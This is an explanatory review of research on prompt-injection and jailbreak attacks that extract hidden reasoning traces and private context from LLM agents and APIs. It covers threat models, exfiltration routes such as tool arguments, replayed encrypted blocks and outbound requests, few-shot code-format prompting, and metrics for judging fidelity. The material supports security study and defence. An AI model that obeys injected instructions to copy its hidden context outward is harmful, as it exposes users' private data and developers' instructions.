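# Prompt-injection attacks that extract hidden reasoning from LLM agents

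## What does an LLM agent keep hidden, and how could an attacker reach it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are LLMs that generate a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the trace, a model splits a problem into parts, tries out approaches, checks intermediate results and corrects itself. The main commercial providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not show the trace to users. Hidden reasoning is a trace that the provider withholds.

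Researchers have nevertheless obtained what appears to be the hidden reasoning of these models. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) did so with models from all three companies in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different method on models from Google and Anthropic in *EchoCoT*. Both methods are extraction attacks, which make a model output material that its provider or developer wanted to keep hidden.

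An attacker might want more than an agent's reasoning. An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as search, email or code execution. During a task, its context (everything the model reads at a given step) accumulates the developer's instructions, saved facts about the user and the contents of the user's files alongside the reasoning.

### One email, step by step

Suppose Maria uses an assistant that can read her email, check her calendar and send replies. A client, Tom, asks to meet her on Thursday, and she tells the assistant to answer him and find a time.

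Before the model receives Maria's request, the application fills part of the context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions on the assistant's task and limits. It may then add memory, which consists of notes saved from earlier sessions, such as that Maria prefers to meet clients in the morning. Neither normally appears on her screen.

The model then generates some reasoning and a tool call. The tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its input values, called arguments. The application, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

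| Step | What enters the context | What Maria sees |
|---|---|---|
| Maria makes her request | System prompt, tool descriptions, memory, her message | Her own message |
| The model looks up Tom's email | Reasoning, the tool call, the full text of the email | A status line or a reasoning summary, if the application shows one |
| The model looks up Thursday | More reasoning, the tool call, every calendar entry for the day | The same |
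| The model sends a reply | Reasoning about which slot to offer, a tool call with the reply in its arguments, a confirmation | Perhaps a preview of the reply |
| The model reports back | Any last reasoning, the final answer | A sentence saying that Tom has an offer of ten o'clock |

If Maria has a medical appointment at three, a good reply to Tom leaves it out. The trace may well contain it, since the model has to work around the appointment.

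Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes the same kind of loop, using a question about the weather in Paris, and counts the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results as a single turn. The application has to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each tool result so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The reasoning about Tom's email is therefore still in the context when the model writes the reply.

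Whether the reasoning stays in the context after Maria's next message depends on the model. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in each line, while older models in both lines lose it when a new turn begins. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, whose models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns by default. Keeping reasoning longer helps an agent with long tasks, but it also leaves more hidden text in the context for an attacker to target.

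### What the providers show

The providers' rules apply to the API (application programming interface), through which a developer's software sends requests to a model. So the provider's customer is the developer of Maria's assistant, and Maria sees whatever the developer chooses to pass on.

According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, no API setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a reasoning summary, which a separate model writes. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return a summary only on request. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the opening lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest. Some recent models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent, and these are separate from its reasoning. The API sends the customer the full trace in an encrypted reasoning block, which the customer's software stores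 and returns with later requests.

OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning text and offers summaries to customers who opt in, some of whom must first verify their organisation. Each response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens the model used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. When OpenAI's servers do not store the conversation, the API sends the customer the reasoning in encrypted form.

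Google's *Gemini thinking*, in a June 2026 version covering the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes much the same arrangement. Gemini returns the final output by default, a summary of its reasoning on request, an encrypted signature with every step of reasoning, and a count of the thought tokens. In its documentation for Firebase, a platform for app developers, Google calls the summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

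All three companies charge for the full trace, however little of it they show. Customers can therefore learn the length of a trace they cannot read, and check whether text extracted from the model is about that long.

### Why they hide it

Anthropic's main stated reason is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. Its notice to API customers, *Preserved thinking*, describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that a model trained this way can acquire capabilities without the safeguards that came with them. OpenAI also gives distillation as a reason why its API discards old reasoning if a customer moves to a less capable model or another organisation.

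A trace is attractive training material because it contains much that the answer lacks. Qu and colleagues list step-by-step calculations, alternatives the model explored, failed attempts and self-corrections. It is less certain how much protection hiding the trace gives. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that traces they extracted from open-weight models, whose parameters are public, were almost as useful for training a smaller model as the real traces.

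Privacy is another reason, because a model reasons over its whole context and its trace can repeat a calendar entry, a password or a note from memory. In session logs that developers had published online, Panfilov and colleagues found personal details in the encrypted reasoning, including some that users had never typed and that came from the model's memory. Anthropic acknowledges that these encrypted blocks can contain private information that nobody can see by inspecting a transcript. Encryption hides this information from a casual reader, but it also prevents owners from checking the reasoning for secrets before they share a log. As a result, some of the leaks that Panfilov and colleagues found had survived the owners' attempts to clean their logs.

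Hidden traces can also contain harmful content. A model may work through a dangerous request in its trace before declining to answer, and Panfilov and colleagues recovered hazardous information from traces whose visible answers were refusals. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers who run the company's open-weight models themselves, advises against showing raw traces to end users because they may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, gives "safety" as the company's reason for showing only summaries.

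Hiding traces to prevent distillation protects the provider's investment as well as the public, and this reason would apply even to a trace with nothing private or dangerous in it. However, Qu and colleagues point out that traces help researchers diagnose models and watch for unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Outsiders studying a commercial model have only a summary to work with.

### Two attackers with different aims

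Panfilov and colleagues distinguish a first-party attacker, who works with reasoning from their own account, from a third-party attacker, who targets someone else's. This distinction applies to the whole subject because the two attackers have different goals and capabilities.

An attacker who is an API customer trying to extract the model's hidden reasoning writes the system prompt and the task, defines the tools, and decides what each tool returns. The customer sees the final answer, the arguments of every tool call, the token count and often a summary of the reasoning. Qu and colleagues assume an attacker with these powers but no access to the model's parameters or internal states. Lu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only submit prompts and read the visible response. The attacker in the work of Panfilov and colleagues also collects encrypted reasoning blocks and sends them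 back in new requests. A success rate measured for an attacker with one set of powers is weak evidence of how often an attacker with different powers would succeed.

Customers are under little time pressure, so they can run the same attack on thousands of questions, compare the length of each result with the reported token count and keep the best. They also need a lot of text, because a few sentences of reasoning are of little use for distillation.

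The outsider, who is Tom or someone posing as him, wants Maria's data. He cannot change her assistant's system prompt or tools and sees no token counts or summaries, but he can send an email that the assistant will read. He sees what the assistant does next only if some of it comes back to him, for instance in the reply. He needs far less than the customer does, though, because one password is enough and a paraphrase of Maria's medical appointment harms her as much as a verbatim copy. An outsider may instead search public session logs for encrypted blocks from other people's agents.

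### Injection or jailbreak

Both attackers usually use prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a sentence in an email, but this training doesn't always work, and a model can still follow a well-placed command in the email.

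A prompt injection is direct if the user types it, as when a customer asks for the model's hidden reasoning. It is indirect if it arrives in a web page, a file or a tool result. For example, Tom could hide an instruction in an email that Maria's agent reads, and Maria may never notice it.

When the user is the attacker, some authors call the same act a jailbreak, because the user is breaking the model's restrictions and nobody else's session is under attack. Panfilov and colleagues call their extraction method a jailbreak and use "prompt injection" for cases where an attacker plants a poisoned reasoning block in another person's work. Qu and colleagues use "injection" for instructions that a customer feeds to the model through a tool the customer built. The channel makes this an indirect injection, even though the attacker is the only person involved. Because authors use these terms differently,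 it is safer to judge the threat by what the attacker controls.

### The ways out

An attack succeeds only if the hidden text ends up somewhere the attacker can read it. The most obvious place is the visible answer. To guard it, Anthropic's API may refuse requests for the model's internal reasoning on six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Tool arguments are less conspicuous because they look like ordinary work, and whoever runs the tool receives them as plain text.

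Attackers could reach hidden reasoning through encrypted blocks because the blocks worked outside the conversation that produced them. Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unmodified blocks in other sessions and other accounts. Panfilov and colleagues used this to build an extraction attack. According to Qu and colleagues, the affected providers had patched it by August 2026.

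Finally, an outbound request is any message or web request that an agent sends outside the user's systems. If an injected instruction gets the agent to open a web address that contains private text, the website's owner can read that text in the server log, even if the agent's replies to the user look normal.

| Route | Who can use it | How the hidden text leaves | Conditions and status |
|---|---|---|---|
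| Visible answer | API customer; an outsider only if the answer reaches them | The model writes its reasoning, or other hidden context, as part of its response | Lu and colleagues tested it on open-weight models; Anthropic may refuse such requests on some models |
| Tool argument | API customer who supplies the tool; outsider who receives what the tool sends | The model copies hidden text into a field of the tool call | Qu and colleagues tested the customer's version on three open-weight and five commercial models |
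| Replayed encrypted reasoning block | API customer with their own blocks; outsider with blocks from published logs | A second model from the same provider receives the block and writes out its contents | Panfilov and colleagues showed it for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; patched by August 2026 |
| Outbound request | Outsider | The agent puts private text into a message or web address that leads to the attacker | Needs an agent that can send messages or open web pages |

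## How can researchers tell extracted reasoning from an invented explanation?

A language model can describe how it reached an answer even when it no longer has access to its reasoning. For example, it can solve an equation a second time and present that solution as its original reasoning. The new account will read well and probably contain the right steps, so a reader who has never seen the real trace has little reason to doubt it.

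Qu and colleagues measured how much such accounts overlap with the real trace. They used three models whose traces they could read: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2, in versions from February to June 2026. They asked each model a question and, in the next turn, requested its complete reasoning. On average, the accounts reproduced 9% to 15% of the trace's tokens in exactly matching stretches. The researchers also had a separate model write a plausible trace from the question, the answer and a summary of the real trace, and this text reproduced 9% to 16%.

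Invented traces can still be good training material, so a trace's usefulness doesn't show whether it was extracted or invented. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to expand summaries from commercial APIs into full-length traces. They trained a small model on these invented traces, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. The resulting model was about as good at mathematics as one trained on extracted traces. To tell whether a trace is a copy of a model's hidden reasoning, researchers have to compare it with the original, which outsiders can normally do only with open-weight models.

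### Three traces for every question

Even researchers who can read the real trace have to decide which trace to compare with the extracted text, because the instructions that an attack adds to the prompt may change how the model reasons. Lu and colleagues therefore recorded three texts for each question: r0, the trace the model generates under normal prompting; r1, the trace it generates under attack; and r2, the text that the attack brings into the visible answer. The model writes r1 and r2 in the same run and r0 in a separate one.

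| Pair | What the comparison measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | How closely the exposed text copies the reasoning behind it | The model wrote a new account |
| r0 and r1 | How far the model still reasons as it normally would | The attack changed the reasoning, or the model varies a lot between runs |
| r0 and r2 | How close the attacker's text is to normal reasoning | Any of these |

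Lu and colleagues scored each pair with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its most common form the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the longest common subsequence ÷ (length of text A + length of text B)

The score runs from 0 to 1, but r0 and r1 score well below 1 even without a serious attack, because a model words its reasoning differently each time. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning after thinking, the two traces scored 0.379.

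Results from two models show why researchers need r1. Under attack, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.370 for r0 and r1 but only 0.255 for r1 and r2, so it apparently reasoned much as usual and copied little of that reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.208 for r0 and r1 and 0.621 for r1 and r2, so it copied its reasoning fairly closely, but the attack seems to have changed that reasoning. A researcher who had only r0 and r2 would have seen scores of 0.222 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.158 for Qwen3.6-27B and concluded that gpt-oss-20b leaked more.

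A high similarity score between r1 and r2 does not prove copying. Two solutions to the same maths problem share numbers, names and stock phrases, so r2 will somewhat resemble r1 even if the model copied nothing. To check for this, Lu and colleagues attacked the same questions several times and compared each exposed text with the trace from its own run and with traces from the other runs. A true copy should match the trace from its own run much better. For Qwen3-14B, the ROUGE-L scores differed only slightly, at 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for other runs. Matching each exposed text to a trace by score identified the correct trace 33% of the time. Guessing would do equally well if there were three runs per question, but Lu and colleagues do not state how many they compared.

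The score of about 0.2 in the test across runs is hard to reconcile with their other results. For the same model and what appear to be the same attack settings, the score for r1 and r2 is 0.482 in one experiment, 0.618 when they computed it on untruncated traces, and 0.730 in a third comparison. They do not explain why it drops in the test across runs. Until someone does, their scores are more useful for comparing conditions within one experiment than for measuring how much text a model revealed.

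### Measuring a near-verbatim copy

Qu and colleagues set a stricter standard, with one measure for length and another for wording. The first is the length error:

length error = | tokens in the extracted text ÷ tokens in the trace − 1 |

The second is Token-EM, where EM stands for exact match:

Token-EM = tokens of the trace recovered in exactly matching spans ÷ all tokens of the trace

Token-EM still counts matching spans when text between them is extra or missing. Neither Token-EM nor length error is enough alone. An extraction that contained the whole trace followed by an equal amount of invented text would have a perfect Token-EM of 1 but a length error of 1. An invented explanation exactly as long as the trace would have a length error of 0 but a Token-EM near 0.1.

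The attack success rate, ASR@x, is therefore the share of attempts with a Token-EM of at least x/100 and a length error of at most 1 − x/100. Qu and colleagues report it at 90, 95 and 99 because the field has no agreed definition of a successful extraction. Earlier studies often treat an exact match above 0.90 as near-verbatim.

Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens and an attacker extracts 940, with a Token-EM of 0.92. The length error is |940 ÷ 1,000 − 1| = 0.06. The attempt succeeds under ASR@90, which requires a length error of at most 0.10 and a Token-EM of at least 0.90. It fails both requirements of ASR@95, which are a length error of at most 0.05 and a Token-EM of at least 0.95. The extracted text has 920 of the trace's tokens in matching spans, lacks 80, and includes 20 tokens that match nothing. Its ROUGE-L, computed on tokens, would be at least 1,840 ÷ 1,940, or about 0.95. By comparison,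 the ROUGE-L scores of 0.5 or 0.6 in the work of Lu and colleagues are far from near-verbatim recovery.

Lu and colleagues tried several scores based on meaning, since a trace can be reworded without losing its substance. For one of them, Step F1, GPT-5 mini splits two traces into single steps and matches the steps that mean the same. Step F1 is poor at telling a copy from a retelling, because a competent retelling contains nearly all the right steps and differs from a copy only in its exact wording. In their baseline without the attack, the text that Qwen3-14B wrote for the user scored 0.907 against r0, although r0 came from a different run and the model could not have copied it. The ROUGE-L for the same pair was 0.263.

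### Substitutes for the trace in closed models

For closed models, outside researchers have neither r0 nor r1, so they can use only the reported token count and the summary, if there is one.

Panfilov and colleagues relied mainly on comparing token counts. For 120 programming problems, they sent each extracted text back to the model that had done the reasoning and recorded the provider's token count for it. For most problems, this was close to the number of reasoning tokens the provider originally reported. They assumed the reported counts were exact, because providers bill by them, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the extracted text exactly matches the private reasoning.

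Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Qu and colleagues had to use a public tokenizer for the commercial models, so even a perfect copy could have had a different token count. Most of their extractions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (69% and 66%) differed from the reported length by between 10% and 30%. Different tokenizers may explain part of the gap and missing text the rest, but researchers cannot tell from the count how much each contributed.

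Javaheri and colleagues applied a tighter test to traces they extracted with a variant of Panfilov and colleagues' attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they accepted a text only if its token count was within 1% or three tokens of the reported count, whichever was larger. Over 99% of the texts passed. They had to be more lenient with GPT-5 mini because they found that by September 2026 the API was rounding its reasoning-token count to multiples of 64, although OpenAI's documentation describes the count as exact. For a 200-token trace, 64 tokens is about a third of the length.

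Text of the right length can still have the wrong words. Qu and colleagues sorted their failed attempts on open-weight models by cause, and one cause was text of about the right length with rewritten content. Based on their figures, these rewrites made up roughly 3% of all extractions of about the right length for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8% for GLM-5.2 and 22% for Qwen3.5-Plus. A length match is therefore fairly good evidence of copying for some models and weaker evidence for others, and there are no such figures for commercial models. A match is also weaker evidence if the attacker was aiming for it. Qu and colleagues used the length error to improve their attack and to choose between its outputs, so some of the agreement in length comes from that search.

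The summary provides a check on content. Qu and colleagues used it in two ways:

summary token recall = tokens of the summary that also occur in the extracted text ÷ all tokens of the summary

entailment score = claims in the summary that the extracted text supports ÷ all claims in the summary

Both formulas start from the summary because a faithful trace contains much that the summary omits, and recovering that material should not lower an attacker's score.

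Recall ignores word order, and any long text about the same problem will contain many of the summary's words. To test how well recall tracks fidelity, Qu and colleagues compared it with the true token overlap in 1,024 examples from the open-weight models. The rank correlation was 0.532, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was generally stronger when the lengths matched. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries in those examples, so the correlation may differ for the summaries that Google and Anthropic supply.

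For the entailment score, GPT-5 nano split each summary into single claims and judged whether the extracted text supported them. The average scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are high, but a new, correct solution to the same problem would probably support most of the claims too, and a text written from the summary would support nearly all of them. Qu and colleagues guarded against the second possibility by withholding the summary's text from the model that refined their attack.

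The summary may also be wrong. Panfilov and colleagues describe a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition for which the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning shows an orderly derivation. In the text they extracted, the model recognises the problem and states the answer before working anything out. They count this as one of many unfaithful summaries. They may well be right, but only if the extracted text is accurate. A researcher who trusted the summary would conclude from the same mismatch that the extracted text was inaccurate.

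Extracted text is more convincing when it contains details the model could not have guessed. Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from real users' published sessions and found 704 private items in it, such as passwords and API keys. All but 64 of these also appeared in the visible conversation. Their method gives the decoding model the encrypted block without the conversation, so a matching password almost certainly came from the block, though the sentences around it might still be a paraphrase. Qu and colleagues have weaker evidence for the commercial models. They point to oddities in the extracted text, such as imaginary Google searches and sudden switches into Chinese. These look like raw reasoning, but a model could also produce them while writing something new.

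### Choices that raise or lower a success rate

Two research teams could attack the same model equally well but publish very different success rates if one allowed more tries per question. Qu and colleagues collected up to three candidate texts per question and kept the one with the smallest length error. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who made three tries and could recognise a successful one would succeed 49% of the time. Keeping the best text is a fair way to model a patient customer who can see token counts, but it overstates the risk from someone who gets only one try or can't see the counts.

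The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. For the open-weight models, Qu and colleagues kept every question in the denominator and counted a run as a failure if the model never called their tool. This gave an ASR@90 of 66.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on their main test set. Leaving out the runs without a tool call would have raised it to 72%. Refusals should also count as failures, because otherwise an attack that a model usually refuses would be judged only on the few runs it didn't refuse.

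The summary-based scores for commercial models cover only questions that had a summary and an extraction within 30% of the reported length. This was 119 of 400 questions for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 95 of 400 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average entailment score of 0.99 for Opus therefore describes less than a quarter of the attempts, partly because the API returned a summary for only 31.5% of the questions.

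Lu and colleagues computed similarity only for outputs that their software could parse into reasoning and an answer, which affects the results of one defence test. When only a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to keep its reasoning out of the visible answer, 78.2% of outputs were parseable and the similarity between r0 and r2 was 0.288. With a model trained to resist injected instructions, the similarity was 0.277, but only 50% of outputs were parseable. Counting unparseable outputs as zero would lower the scores to 0.225 and 0.139, making the second more than a third lower than the first.

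The attack can also change the trace it is meant to copy. Qu and colleagues ask the model from the start to save its reasoning with a tool, then score the extracted text (r2 in Lu and colleagues' terms) against the trace the model generates under that request (r1). To check whether the request had disturbed the reasoning, Qu and colleagues compared the final answers with the normal ones, and they agreed in 84% to 93% of cases. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the trace generated without the request (r0), because a model can reach the same answer by different routes. If an attack made a model reason more briefly, the trace would be easier to copy and the success rate would rise, even though the attacker would get less of the reasoning they wanted.

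### Privacy leaks need a different count

Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from 6,708 published sessions and found private information in 0.3% of the blocks. That figure mostly reflects how rarely a block contained anything private, not the share of blocks the researchers managed to read. Comparing it with an ASR@90 of 66.4% therefore does not show that the attack on encrypted blocks was far less effective.

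The leak rate also depends on whether leaks are counted by block or by session. In the same data, sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions contained a leak in at least one block.

A privacy leak and a near-verbatim copy can each occur without the other. A paraphrase of Maria's medical appointment would still harm her even though it fails ASR@90, while a word-for-word copy of the reasoning about a textbook equation would pass ASR@99 without harming anyone's privacy. A privacy study therefore has to report how often sensitive material was present, how often it leaked, and whether the study is counting items, blocks or sessions.

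### A faithful copy may not explain the answer

Even an extraction that passes every test and matches the trace token for token shows the attacker only what the model wrote before it answered, which is not necessarily what made it give that answer. Lu and colleagues review earlier research in which models justified biased or wrong answers without mentioning what had influenced them, and reasoning models often left out hints that had affected their answers. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the internal trace as text they can record and do not claim that it is the model's true thought process.

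If the extracted text is accurate, Claude Opus 4.8 stated its answer to the geometry problem before calculating, so the calculation may have had little to do with how it reached that answer. Someone who wants training data can still use the calculation, but a safety researcher who wants to know why the model gave that answer would need other evidence, such as tests of whether changing parts of the reasoning changes the answer.

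## Can prompting alone make a model write out its hidden reasoning?

The simplest attack is to ask the model for its reasoning. Qu and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models, one turn after the answer, and got no near-verbatim copies on 360 test questions.

One likely reason is that the trace was no longer in the context after the turn ended, so each model had only the question and its own answer to work from. Attackers don't face this obstacle with newer models that keep earlier reasoning in context.

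However, a model can fail to repeat its reasoning even when the trace is still in its context. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason about a problem and then repeat that reasoning in the same response. The ROUGE-L between the trace and the visible text was only 0.132. Asking the model to think step by step in its visible answer did no better, at 0.118. The scores were low partly because a system prompt had told the model to write only the final answer after its trace.

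Models also seem to treat a visible answer as a finished explanation for a reader. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) switched off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to work step by step in its answer. For one probability problem, it wrote a numbered list with a bold heading for each case. When they used a much more insistent prompt that ruled out shortcuts and summaries, the average response on 80 competition maths problems fell from 906 tokens to 670, and accuracy stayed at 36.3%.

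### Setting a pattern with worked examples

Reasoning Exposure Prompting (REP), the method of Lu and colleagues, relies more on examples than on the request itself. The attacker has their own model, called the shadow model, answer a few questions from a public dataset. Each question becomes a worked example that shows the shadow model's reasoning twice, once where a model normally reasons and again, formatted like program output, in the visible response. The attacker puts these examples before the target question and asks for the same format.

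Language models are good at continuing patterns. After three examples in which visible reasoning comes before the answer, the most likely continuation is visible reasoning about the new question.

Lu and colleagues compared formats on 500 questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning problems. Qwen3-14B was both the target and the shadow model, so the examples were in the target's own style. To simulate a provider's protection, they used a system prompt that confined the reasoning to the trace. This prompt is probably weaker than the training and filters of a commercial service.

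| Prompt | ROUGE-L of r1 and r2 | Parseable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat the reasoning, no examples | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Request to think step by step, no examples | 0.118 | 86.8% |
| Three examples with the reasoning repeated as plain text | 0.156 | 69.2% |
| Three examples in one of five code-like formats | 0.451 to 0.482 | 78.2% to 85.0% |

The choice among the code-like formats made little difference. The best one scored 0.482 in this comparison and 0.502 in a repeat run, so the gaps between formats are not much larger than the variation between runs. Prompts with one example scored 0.444, nearly as high as those with three.

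The examples did not have to come from the same dataset as the target question, but their source affected the length of the exposed text. It averaged 1,115 tokens with examples from OpenThoughts and 617 with examples from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

One of the published outputs answers a question about the chance of drawing a pink tie from a box of 20 ties, 8 of them pink. The exposed text repeats the opening of the trace almost word for word. Near the end, the trace checks the total again and works out the probability a second way, but the exposed text goes straight to the answer.

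### Is it the code or the labels?

Lu and colleagues suggest that code-like formats work through a "code-paradigm transfer effect". Developers mainly use ordinary conversations to train models to keep their reasoning hidden. The models have also learned from vast amounts of code, notebooks and terminal logs, in which a command to print a file is followed by the file's exact contents. A prompt that looks like such a log may lead the model to copy text exactly, because its training to hide reasoning included few prompts of this kind.

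To test this, they removed the code from their best format in steps. The full version scored 0.502, a version with only a command and a file name scored 0.441, and one with ordinary labels for the reasoning and the answer scored 0.353. The scores fell in the predicted order, and the share of parseable outputs hardly changed.

But the version with ordinary labels, which contains no code, still accounts for about 60% of the rise from 0.132 to 0.502. It also scored more than twice as high as the plain-text examples in the table, which had no labels. Clearly marking where the reasoning belongs therefore seems to produce much of the increase, and code adds to it. The test covered one model and changed only the prompt, so the part of the hypothesis about training is still untested.

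### Six open-weight models

Lu and colleagues then gave the same examples from Qwen3-14B to six models.

| Target | ROUGE-L of r1 and r2 | ROUGE-L of r0 and r1 | Same final answer | Average length of exposed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.337 | 33.8% | 1,115 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.328 | 24.4% | 895 tokens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.208 | 38.4% | 942 tokens |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.188 | 0.248 | 39.4% | 542 tokens |
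| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.370 | 35.6% | 203 tokens |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.421 | 15.8% | 861 tokens |

Qwen3-14B's scores of 0.618 here and 0.482 in the comparison of formats probably come from the same outputs, since both experiments report exactly the same share of parseable outputs and answer-match rate. The researchers apparently shortened the texts before scoring them in the comparison of formats. On full texts, the plain request to repeat the reasoning scores 0.141, so REP's advantage is larger than it appears in the first table.

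The paper calls Qwen3.6-27B "essentially immune" because the text the model exposed has little in common with its normal reasoning. However, the model reasoned differently under attack, and it copied much of that altered reasoning into the exposed text.

Qwen3-235B, the largest of the six models, exposed the least, but size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In an appendix, Qwen3-235B scores 0.394 with examples from the same shadow model, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.869. The paper does not explain why Qwen3-235B's score doubled.

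Only about a third of Qwen3-14B's answers under REP matched its normal answers. If REP really changed the rest, the exposed reasoning would mostly not be the reasoning behind the model's normal answers. But a plain request to repeat the reasoning had an answer-match rate of only 38.6%, so REP itself accounts for a drop of about five percentage points. When Qu and colleagues ran REP on their three models and had another model judge whether two answers reached the same conclusion, 88% to 93% matched. Lu and colleagues may have used a stricter comparison that rejects equivalent answers in different words. Gemma-4-31B's 15.8% match rate is harder to interpret because the paper gives no rate for that model without REP. Until someone checks those answers by hand, the model's high copying score is poor evidence that an attacker would get its normal reasoning.

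The paper's main text also rules out attacks on commercial models, but an appendix describes one on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model wrote visible reasoning averaging 1,607 tokens, and 94% of its outputs were parseable. Without access to the hidden reasoning, nobody outside Google can tell how much of this text was copied from it.

### Making the model reason in the open

A customer who only wants useful reasoning does not need to copy a hidden trace. Many APIs let customers switch hidden reasoning off, and the model may then reason in its visible output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking switched off and found that visible reasoning persisted, most often on open-ended questions and least often on true-or-false ones. Step-by-step prompts could increase it.

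Luo and colleagues turned this tendency into a method for studying frontier models, in experiments they finished before 9 September 2026. They switched hidden reasoning off and gave the model a tool with a single text field for its working. An API setting forced the model to call this tool first. The tool only acknowledged the text, and the model could then write more or give its answer. Because hidden reasoning was off, the model had no trace to copy, so the text in the tool was new. The method goes a little beyond prompting, since it needs an API with custom tools and forced tool calls.

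GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the researchers used its lowest level. At that level, the tool's description strongly affected how many hidden reasoning tokens Astra used. When the description required an exhaustive account, Astra used an average of 594 visible tokens and 1,386 hidden ones on the maths problems. With a gentler description, it used 1,755 visible tokens and 14 hidden ones.

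To check that the text was real working and not decoration, Luo and colleagues measured whether it helped the models solve problems. These are the results on the 80 maths problems:

| Model | Reasoning off | Hidden reasoning at high effort | Reasoning in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
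| GPT-6 Astra | Not possible | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Coding results were similar. The benefit was less consistent on a test of difficult academic questions, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 24% to 27% with the tool, compared with 33% with hidden reasoning. The large gains in maths are good evidence that the models used the text to reach their answers, but they do not show that the hidden reasoning would have followed the same steps.

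The method has already stopped working on some models. It produced text in every completed run on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed in every test on Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5 refused to use the reasoning tool, but still showed its working when asked the same maths question directly. For the two Fable models, the API rejected the settings the method needs. Luo and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

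### What the frontier models wrote

Astra's reasoning was the shortest of the four models' and the hardest to compress with a standard file-compression program, a sign that it contained little repetition. Luo and colleagues also had a model map each maths solution as a tree, with a new branch wherever the reasoning tried an alternative or went back to an earlier step. Astra's trees had a median of 27 nodes, compared with 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 136 for Claude Sonnet 5. Median depth was similar for all four, at 11 to 13 steps, so Astra's trees were smaller because they branched much less.

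Astra also left out routine steps. When counting the valence electrons in a molecule, Sol and Opus first stated how many each carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atom contributes, while Astra wrote only the three subtotals and their sum. All four models' traces contained broadly the same kinds of work, such as planning, calculating and checking.

Terse reasoning was harder for weaker models to use. The researchers gave other models Astra's working without its final answer message and asked them to answer the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 of the 80 problems wrong, and in 15 of those, the text it received contained the correct answer. Stronger models were nearly as accurate as Astra.

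Some of these differences may come from the method. The models did not all get the same tool description, and every model except Sonnet 5 wrote less on the maths problems than it normally uses for hidden reasoning. Astra probably does reason more briefly, though, because its hidden reasoning is also the shortest by the API's count. The API counts 2,903 tokens per maths problem for Astra, 5,526 for Sol and more than 24,000 for each Claude model. OpenAI has also reported that Astra reasons in fewer tokens.

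### A copy, or another attempt at the problem?

If an attack copies the trace, the extracted text should resemble it more closely than a second run would.

Luo and colleagues compared the text from the forced tool with ordinary reasoning traces on two open-weight models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ROUGE-L score was 0.198 between two ordinary traces and 0.188 between an ordinary trace and the tool text. For GLM-5.2, the scores were 0.196 and 0.171. The tool text looks like another attempt at the problem by the same model. The researchers consider it a useful stand-in for hidden reasoning but say they cannot establish that it is the hidden reasoning itself.

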